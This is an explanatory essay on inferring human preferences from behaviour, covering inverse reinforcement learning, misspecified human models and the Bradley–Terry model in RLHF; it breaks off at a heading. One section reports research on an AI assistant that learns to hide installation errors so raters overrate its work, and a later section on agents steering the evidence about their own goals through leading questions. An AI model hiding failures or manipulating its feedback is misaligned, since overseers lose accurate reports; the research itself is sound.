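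How much a machine can infer about what a person wants from their choices depends on how the person learns. One kind of learner eventually does about as well, on average, as if they had always taken the best option. The machine can guess that the best option is whatever this person chose last, and over time these guesses lose hardly more reward than the person's own mistakes. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the rewards of the other options. For example, a subscriber who has settled on thrillers has no reason to reveal whether they like comedies almost as much or find them boring.

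The other kind of learner forms ever better estimates of the rewards but keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise. This person goes on watching the occasional comedy, and how often they do so reveals how much they like comedies:

r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) · ln(p(a) / p(b))

If 70% of the films a person chooses are thrillers and 20% are comedies, then thrillers are worth 1.25 more to them than comedies at β = 1, or 0.42 more at β = 3. The machine can recover the whole reward function this way if the designer tells it β and fixes the sum of the rewards.

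## What behaviour cannot reveal, and what a wrong human model does

A machine could watch a perfectly rational person forever and still not identify that person's reward function. Someone who always orders coffee may value it slightly more than tea or far more. They may even value everything at 0, which would make every choice optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed this ambiguity in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning.

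Even more reward functions fit people's behaviour when they act over many steps. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identified which changes to a reward function preserve the ranking of all policies. These include multiplying every reward by the same positive number and shifting reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed. If a bus is on time half the time, a passenger who gets a reward of 10 from a punctual bus and 0 from a late one will take it as readily as a passenger who gets 5 either way.

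The remaining change, potential shaping, gives a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves. If Φ(s) is the bonus attached to state s, and γ is the discount factor, a step from s to s′ earns an extra

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a hotel lobby carries a bonus of 10. A guest gains 9 by walking in and loses 10 by walking out one step later, which is a loss of 9 when discounted to the moment of entry. The two cancel, so the bonus doesn't affect whether guests visit the lobby, and watching them can't reveal it.

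Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other. A machine that confuses two such functions does no worse in the person's own surroundings, but it can go wrong in different ones. For example, if the company makes every bus punctual, the first passenger gets 10 from each ride and the second still gets 5.

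### Wishes and ways of choosing

If a person acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can resolve the relevant ambiguity about their objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that is harder to resolve, which arises when the machine doesn't know how good the person is at getting what they want.

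Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the output of a planner, p, which turns a reward function, R, into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. They assume the machine knows this policy completely, so it has nothing left to learn from observation. It only has to split the policy into the right p and the right R.

Suppose Maya orders coffee whenever she can choose between coffee and tea. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

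| How Maya chooses | What Maya wants |
|---|---|
| always picks the best option | coffee |
| always picks the worst option | tea |
| orders coffee regardless of what she wants | anything at all |

The last row works for any policy and any reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice, because scientists can use either theory to make the predictions. The choice of explanation does matter for a machine that serves Maya, because it should bring coffee under one explanation and tea under another.

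Without further assumptions, the machine can't even limit the damage very well. Whatever it does, under some reward function it will lose at least half of the most it could lose. If serving Maya the wrong drink counts as a loss of 1, a machine that tosses a coin loses 0.5 on average whichever drink she prefers, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss.

An obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They argue that this doesn't favour the true pair:

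1. Any pair that fits gives the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
2. The policy in turn gives some absurd pairs in one or two short steps. One combines a planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that looks only one action ahead with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy says. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
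3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code. The true pair therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple and fits equally well.
4. The pair that people would accept as right is probably much more complex, because it has to describe human error in detail.

They offer the last step as a conjecture. One of their reasons is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to include both this bias and its size, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

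"About as simple" is also open to objection. Differences in program length depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the true pair the shortest program. If each extra bit halves the prior, as in Hibbard's design, a pair whose program is 10 bits shorter starts out about 1,000 times as probable. That could be enough to put the true pair ahead of the absurd pairs if the fourth step were wrong. A difference that large is less likely between the true pair and its opposite, since "pick the best" and "pick the worst" take about equally long to write.

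### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planners, which they can't derive from observation. One example is Boltzmann rationality with a positive β. This assumption excludes the Maya who always picks the worst option, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because people's errors follow patterns. They hope a weaker set of assumptions will be enough.

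People do seem able to judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share normative assumptions, which a designer could try to copy. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The designer would still have to decide whose judgements to copy, and when to ask for them.

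The designer could also use evidence other than choices, such as asking Maya what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour, so it doesn't settle the matter by itself. If she always picks the worst option, she might also give the answer that serves her worst. The designer has to assume that she answers sincerely, which is reasonable but again an assumption about her planner.

Examining how a person makes decisions might reveal more about what they want than watching their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by losing. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. She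 calls in both cases, but inspecting her decision procedure would reveal her goal. With a real person, an observer would first have to identify which brain activity represents "chance of winning".

A third reply is that many tasks don't require the true pair. A machine that only has to predict or imitate Maya can use any pair that fits her behaviour, because they all imply the same actions. The true pair matters when people want a machine to do better than they would themselves.

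In his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation, and asks for any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. To improve on the person's choices, the machine has to identify which entries in the table are mistakes, so it needs a model of human error. Christiano considers this the hard part of the problem. More data can't help, since the table already contains everything the person would do.

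### Which mistakes in the model do harm

Designers must choose a human model, and it will be wrong in some ways. Skalse and Abate asked which errors still leave a machine with a usable reward function if it has unlimited data. Their weaker standard for "usable" requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

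| Model the machine uses | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| the person always acts optimally | none | none, and it fails even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the person sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| maximum causal entropy, a relative of Ziebart and colleagues' model | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

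The Boltzmann entry under the weaker standard is encouraging because a person's slips can follow almost any pattern, as long as the best action is the most common one in every situation. But this condition excludes a daily smoker who wants to quit, and many of the errors a helpful machine should correct are habits like this.

All three models fail if the machine is wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions lead to results. In the hotel lobby example, suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but the correct one is 0.8. The machine can't tell whether guests get the lobby bonus of 10, because the bonus cancels out at 0.9. At 0.8, walking in adds 9 and walking out subtracts only 8, a net gain of 1 per visit. A machine that inferred such a bonus and then planned with the correct discount factor would have a reason to keep going in and out.

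In general, the profit is the bonus times the difference between the two discount factors. However small the difference, a large enough bonus can outweigh everything the person really cares about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, made this precise with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1. Any error in the discount factor or about how actions lead to results, however slight, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they regard as very large.

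Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a large change in reward. With β = 1, someone who values coffee 0.01 more than tea orders it 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 less orders it 49.75% of the time. A human model that is off by half a percentage point could confuse the two, although they have opposite preferences. The distance used in the proof ignores the size of the stakes, so this is the worst possible error by that measure, even though neither person would much mind getting the wrong drink.

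These theorems describe what a machine might infer if it can choose any reward function that fits. A machine biased towards small rewards would be unlikely to infer a huge bonus for visiting a lobby. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still included.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied machines that know the form of the reward function and have to estimate its parameters, θ. Their first result is also negative, because a machine with an almost perfect model of a person can still get θ badly wrong. Suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ describes which end they tend to prefer. The machine sees a setting of 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ below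 0.001 also have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to choose settings extremely close to 0.9. If the range of those settings is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so a model that omits it is almost perfect, even though the setting the machine saw is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, because the quirk has to be at exactly the point that the machine happens to observe. They proved a reassuring result for better-behaved models:

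E[ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ\* is the true value and θ̃ is the machine's estimate. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action depends on θ. Halving D halves the limit on the error.

The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone comes to prefer chocolate to vanilla as their reward for chocolate rises, a further rise never makes them switch back. Hong and colleagues think the condition is natural for many policies, but they give a simple navigation task that violates it.

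They give a similar limit on D for people who are more short-sighted than the machine assumes, but it can be very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit allows D to be as high as 500. If θ is a single number between 0 and 1, the limit then guarantees nothing unless c is above 1,000.

Their experiments suggest that typical errors are much smaller. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A network learned to imitate them, and the machine had to infer the position of the pad from the network's behaviour. As Hong and colleagues moved the machine's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way people played, its estimates of the pad's position steadily improved. Simulated players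 with other biases gave similar results.

Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that it measures error by the distance between parameters. Doubling a reward function can move it far by that measure without changing which actions are best, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs can be very close even though the best actions under one can be the worst under the other.

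I think the two groups' results are compatible, because they concern different amounts of prior knowledge.

In Lunar Lander, the machine's model of the player already included the goal of landing on a pad and was missing only one number. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, which leaves far more room for error.

### Mistakes that help

Human error can make a person's wishes easier to infer, if the machine models the error correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver who has to merge into traffic and may care more or less about speed. They gave the machine four candidate reward functions and the number of steps ahead the driver planned. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who went off the road to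 overtake the car in front.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Typical probability the machine gives the true reward | Normalized return when a machine acts on its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.86 |

With four candidates, 25% is no better than guessing, so the most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing. The figures in the last column come from a second inference method.

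Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 small, randomly generated environments with 64 candidate reward functions. They tested eight kinds of irrationality, including excessive optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. Given enough data, seven of the eight made inference better, at some strength of the irrationality, than it was with a rational person. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.

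The benefit disappears if the machine has the wrong model of the person. Chan and colleagues found that a machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality when people have other biases can end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider when planning. The machine infers that the two rewards are nearly equal.

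The machine often did much better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right kind of human bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness. This fits Hong and colleagues' hopeful result that a more accurate human model gives a smaller error. But a machine needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

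All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that with real people, researchers would first have to find out what each person wanted, and any method of doing so would depend on assumptions about that person's biases. If those assumptions were wrong, the experiment wouldn't expose the error.

### When the true objective is not on the list

A machine can also have a good human model but lack the right candidate objective. When a learner's set of models excludes the truth, with enough data it settles on the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from what it observes, however bad they are. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this result for an AI's model of its surroundings, but the mathematics is the same.

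Suppose the office assistant expects a coffee drinker to walk to the machine on 90% of mornings and a tea drinker on 10%. Its user wants neither drink but walks there on about 60% of mornings to chat. The divergence is 0.31 for coffee and 0.75 for tea, so the assistant comes to favour coffee. After 20 mornings with 12 walks, its odds for coffee over tea are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1.

The assistant is this confident because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. It could notice the problem by also checking how well the most probable candidate fits the behaviour. If a coffee drinker walks over on 90% of mornings, the chance of 12 or fewer walks in 20 mornings is about 1 in 2,400. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) cites earlier methods of this sort, in which a robot judges how well its hypotheses explain a person's input and flags input they can't explain.

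The assistant can't tell from a bad fit what is wrong, though. The user might want something that isn't on the list, or might be a coffee drinker with irregular habits. If the assistant can also adjust β, it may conclude that the user is careless and lose the warning.

Merker and colleagues study a milder problem, in which the right feature is on the list but the person's demonstrations teach it badly. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot uses an existing method to detect which features the demonstrations neglected. It discards its estimates for those features, keeps what it learned about the others, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing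 the pairs that should teach it the most, which mostly differ in the neglected features.

In simulations, this improved the robot's performance by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that starts from the uncorrected demonstrations. In a study with twelve people, the corrected starting point and an explanation of what the robot was unsure about each led to significantly better results, and they worked best together. In that study, the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study didn't test the detection step.

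In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued, because answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the rest. One participant similarly complained about not knowing how much priority to give the feature.

The method still relies on a list of features that includes everything the person cares about. If the arm's noise bothers someone and no feature measures noise, the robot cannot choose a question about it, and the person can only say which of two movements is better.

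## The Bradley–Terry model of raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models also ask people which of two options is better, but the options are answers to the same prompt and many raters make the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the three usual stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for diverging too far from the first-stage model.

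Raters say only which answer they prefer, so inferring scores from their choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality.

### From comparisons to scores

If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, and β is fixed at 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

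The likelihood of a whole set of comparisons is the product of these probabilities. Maximizing a product is the same as minimizing the sum of its negative logarithms, so developers train the reward model to minimize

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w is the answer that won and y_l is the one that lost. A comparison adds 0.31 to this loss if the winner scores 1 higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. If 73% of raters prefer one answer to another, the best fit for that pair is a gap of about 1.

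The last stage maximizes the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, π_ref. The solution is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the loss above. Both answers share a prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the loss depends only on the language model's probabilities. Developers can therefore train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They still assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, since the derivation starts from it.

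### What the formula assumes about people

When used to describe raters, the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each answer has one score, that preferences are never circular, that all raters are equally noisy on every question, and that the chance of an error depends only on the gap between the scores.

Scores are numbers, so they can't represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Raheja and Pochhi explain that people's preferences form such cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons. A group can also produce a cycle even when each member is consistent. If three raters rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The formula fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every comparison.

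Raters also differ in how careful they are. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a quality, q, and assumes the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with probability q and otherwise picks at random. With a score gap of 3, a rater with q = 1 picks the better answer 95% of the time, and one with q = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. Someone who fitted the ordinary formula to the second rater's choices would infer a gap of about 1. If the less careful raters judged all the medical answers, the reward model would underestimate how much better the good ones are.

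The last assumption fails when most people make the same mistake. Horter and colleagues give the example of Linda, a philosophy graduate with a history of activism. Most people think she is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. If a wrong answer wins most of its comparisons against the right one, the Bradley–Terry formula can fit that result only by giving the wrong answer the higher score. More raters would make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

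### Pooling people who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reward models whose input leaves out something that affects the raters' choices, such as who the rater is, what mood they are in or which instructions they received. They call this missing information hidden context. They proved that, when it is present, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average success against all the others.

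The reason is visible in the loss. Suppose raters compare every pair equally often, and let p(a, b) be the share who prefer a to b. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

Σ_b p(a, b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side measures how often answer a wins, and the right side increases with r(a), so an answer that wins more often overall must have a higher score.

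Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. It can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, or leave it out. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant because it wastes their time, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of raters prefer the answer that leaves it out, so that answer gets the higher score.

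With only two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. But suppose the comparisons also include four badly written answers that mention the grant. Everyone prefers the well-written answer that mentions it to these four, and poorer students prefer even the badly written ones to the answer that leaves the grant out.

| Answers in the comparisons | Win rate of the answer without the grant | Win rate of the good answer with the grant |
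|---|---|---|
| these two | 80% | 20% |
| these two and four bad ones | 80% | 84% |

The grant answer now has the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind and 80% of raters still prefer the other answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the well-off users claimed to prefer the bad grant answers to the good grant answer, the good one's win rate would drop from 84% to 20%.

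The extra answers improved the result here only because the poorer students gained enough. If they gained 2 instead of 20, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4, but every rater would still make the same choices, so the reward model would learn the same scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many it has.

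They also found a case where pooling does no harm. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's utility, then under mild conditions the fitted scores rank answers by average utility. That assumption is plausible for passing moods, but not for the grant, where the disagreement is about one kind of answer. Average utility is also not always the better standard. A Borda count gives less weight to extreme utilities, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

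Pairwise data may not show that raters disagree. Suppose half of all raters rank three answers ABC and the other half CBA. Every pair then splits evenly, just as if all the raters had tossed coins. Full rankings would show the difference, because nobody in the divided group puts B first, while coin-tossers would do so a third of the time. Raheja and Pochhi report a more general result by Qin and colleagues, who showed that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) adds that a model with several groups may be recoverable for almost all parameter values but not for exceptional ones.

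### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When raters compare short clips of behaviour, the standard model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Their measure is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing is left to chance,

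regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward available from a position to someone who acts optimally from then on.

Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, so V is minus the distance to the goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4 respectively, and using them in the formula instead predicts that 98% of people would prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

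Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid, then asked them to compare clips of it. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had shown they understood the task. The regret model predicted these better, giving the actual choices a typical probability of about 57% (a loss of 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for summed reward and 50% (0.69) for guessing. Reward functions learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there was little data, though with more data those learned under either model always did.

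*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose based on regret but the machine treats their choices as based on reward. In the example, the machine would learn that a step towards the goal is worth 0 and a step away is worth −2, though both are worth −1. This difference is the potential shaping that Skalse and Abate described, with V as the bonus for each position, so by itself it doesn't change which policies are best.

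A constant error in the reward can do more damage. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the true reward might be −1 per step. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so under the standard model the data fit a reward of +1 per step equally well. An agent that earned +1 per step would avoid the goal forever to keep the task from ending.

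When raters compare complete answers from a language model to the same prompt and the conversation ends there, the two models of raters make the same predictions. Their predictions can differ if the conversation would continue, because an answer that asks a useful question may have produced little reward so far but put the user in a much better position.

### Judging what one can see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only part of what a system did. In their example, an AI assistant installs software by typing commands, and it can add a command that hides error messages. A rater who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried the installation.

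Suppose an untouched system is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6. The rater thinks that 90% of logs without errors come from untouched systems and 10% from hidden failures, so such a log has an expected value of −0.6. The rater would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 27% of the time with full information, but 99% of the time with only the logs.

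Lang and colleagues proved that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, then with enough data RLHF rewards behaviour for how good it looks to the rater. When the resulting policy is worse than the best one, it makes the rater overestimate its performance more than the best policy would, gives up some performance to make a better impression, or does both. An agent that produces a cluttered, overly detailed log is giving up performance to make a better impression.

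Even a careful rater could make this mistake. The 10% estimate could have been accurate when the comparisons began and become wrong only because training on them made hidden failures common. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

A designer who knew what raters believe could build those beliefs into the formula. Sometimes this is enough to recover the true value of every course of events, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, many different assignments of value fit the same choices, and the loss from picking the wrong one could be arbitrarily large. The designer would also have to specify the raters' beliefs, which adds another assumption to the link between choices and values.

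### Repairs

Horter and colleagues, who lower β for choices that are probably biased, calculate it as

β = σ(k · (θ − D))

where D is the estimated probability of bias and the designer chooses k and θ. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8. One sound judgement then outweighs three biased ones. D depends on the answer the rater chose as well as on the question, so someone who avoids the Linda fallacy still counts fully.

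The tests used simulated raters and questions for which a less biased answer was already known. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ using such questions and corrected the bias detector using labelled examples. For a question without a right answer, somebody would have to decide what counts as a bias, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Another approach estimates how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does this from the time a rater takes to choose, assuming that people answer faster when they care more. Because some people are quicker than others, it compares each response time only with others from the same rater. It then fits scores that differ more between the two options when the choice was faster. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry method with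 61–83% of the data, and the advantage depended on the times being informative. Real raters might also choose quickly because the question was easy to read.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) tries to adapt to each new rater from a set of their choices, without retraining. It proves that a simple one-layer transformer can't always do this from the choices alone, even with unlimited examples. In effect, the transformer averages the choices and multiplies the result by a fixed factor. A rater with a preference of strength 1 picks the favourite 73% of the time, a lead of 46 points, and one with a preference of strength 3 picks it 95% of the time, a lead of 91 points. The preference is three times as strong but the lead is only about twice as large, so no single factor converts both leads into the right strengths.

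Sun and colleagues add response times and report that this greatly improved adaptation on synthetic and real data. But their proof is about this type of network. If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula and the comparisons vary enough, ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would eventually recover the rater's preferences.

Other methods replace the single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a probability distribution over scores. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion applied. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, to check how often each reward model ranked the harmful answer above a safe one.

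| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| distribution, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| distribution, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row scores each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so an answer that some raters would find terrible gets a low score. The improvement came from this caution, since without it the distribution did worse than a single score. In the grant example, though, caution would hurt the poorer students again. If leaving the grant out counts as 0 for everyone, mentioning it has a cautious score of −1, so the cautious choice is to leave it out.

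*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, so disagreement can appear as two peaks in the distribution. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the scale is continuous and each answer's rating follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape, as in McFadden's derivation. The method improved accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier models.

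However, both methods draw the two answers' scores independently, as if different people had judged them. In the grant example, everyone prefers the good grant answer to the bad ones. But if the scores for each of these answers peak at a higher value among poorer students than among the rest, independent draws would make a bad answer win at least 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time.

Nash learning, which Raheja and Pochhi also describe, drops scores and looks for a policy whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. This handles cycles, but the policy still depends on whose preferences developers pool.

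### When the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) defends reward models against some of these objections by arguing that only the order of the scores matters when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper proves, under its assumptions about raters' errors, that a model that predicts raters' choices well enough is also likely to rank answers correctly. The model doesn't need to give accurate probabilities, so developers could use an ordinary classifier instead of the Bradley–Terry loss.

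The result of RLHF with a divergence penalty depends on the size of the differences between scores, as well as their order. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer about 22,000 times as often as the other. If the true difference were 0.1, the ratio should be only about 2.7 to 1.

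The sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter when the outcome is uncertain. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, raters who never make mistakes prefer the prize to safety and safety to the loss. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference can be inferred only from raters' mistakes, but with gaps this large raters would almost never make any.

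The defence also assumes that the raters' judgements are a reliable guide to the true order, so it doesn't help when most raters share a fallacy or can't see the hidden error.

### A frozen estimate

RLHF has some of the parts of a value learner. Its candidate objectives are the scoring functions that the reward model could represent, and the Bradley–Terry formula links them to raters' choices. But a value learner keeps a probability for each candidate and updates it as evidence arrives, while standard reward model training keeps only the candidate that fits best. Developers then freeze this candidate and train the language model to score highly on it. As training moves the language model further from its starting point, its scores keep rising, but according to Raheja and Pochhi the true quality of its answers peaks and then declines. Developers can collect new comparisons and repeat the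 process, but the language model doesn't choose its answers in order to learn what raters want.

Lang and colleagues point out that RLHF is a special case of an assistance problem, in which the person's only actions are to state preferences. Rohin Shah and colleagues draw a more general contrast between reward learning, which separates finding out what people want from acting on it, and assistance, which does both with one policy. *AssistanceZero* (2025) makes the related criticism that RLHF doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about the user's goals or ask about them.

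The college chatbot could also ask whether the student is worried about money and mention the grant only if the answer is yes. If the question lowers every user's utility by 0.1, average utility rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.1 = 3.9, compared with 3.2 for always mentioning the grant. The payoff in an assistance game depends on the whole conversation, so the solution includes asking the question. In RLHF, the chatbot learns to ask only if raters, who may see just a single reply, rate the question above an immediate answer.

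The assistant in an assistance game has a goal that refers to the user, because its performance depends on the user's true reward and feedback is only evidence about that reward. In RLHF, the feedback determines the scores, and the scores shape the language model's behaviour. Even a perfect reward model would not define the language model's goal as "whatever the raters want", and what trained models actually pursue is an empirical question. Suppose a model trained this way hid errors, then later learned that its raters had misread the logs and would have hated those errors. RLHF does not guarantee that it would stop hiding them.

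## When the agent can influence the evidence about its own goal

An agent that learns its goal by asking people questions can affect the answers. According to *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), the agent could, for example, choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired, or ask leading questions.

Dewey thought that his value learner couldn't purposely make a candidate utility function more probable, as long as its probabilities obeyed the axioms. The idea is familiar from medicine. A doctor can't order a test in the expectation that it will make an illness more probable, because a positive result would raise the probability, a negative one would lower it, and the two balance out. For an action a and the observation o that follows it, the axioms give

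Σₒ P(o | a) · P(U | a, o) = P(U | a)

The right-hand side still contains the action. Dewey's conclusion also requires

P(U | a) = P(U)

for every action, and no axiom of probability guarantees that. His rule only needs a set of probabilities that sum to one for each complete history. A designer could meet this requirement with a P that makes coffee certain after any history in which the office assistant has pressed a particular button. The assistant could then make coffee the right answer by pressing it.

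### Cake or death

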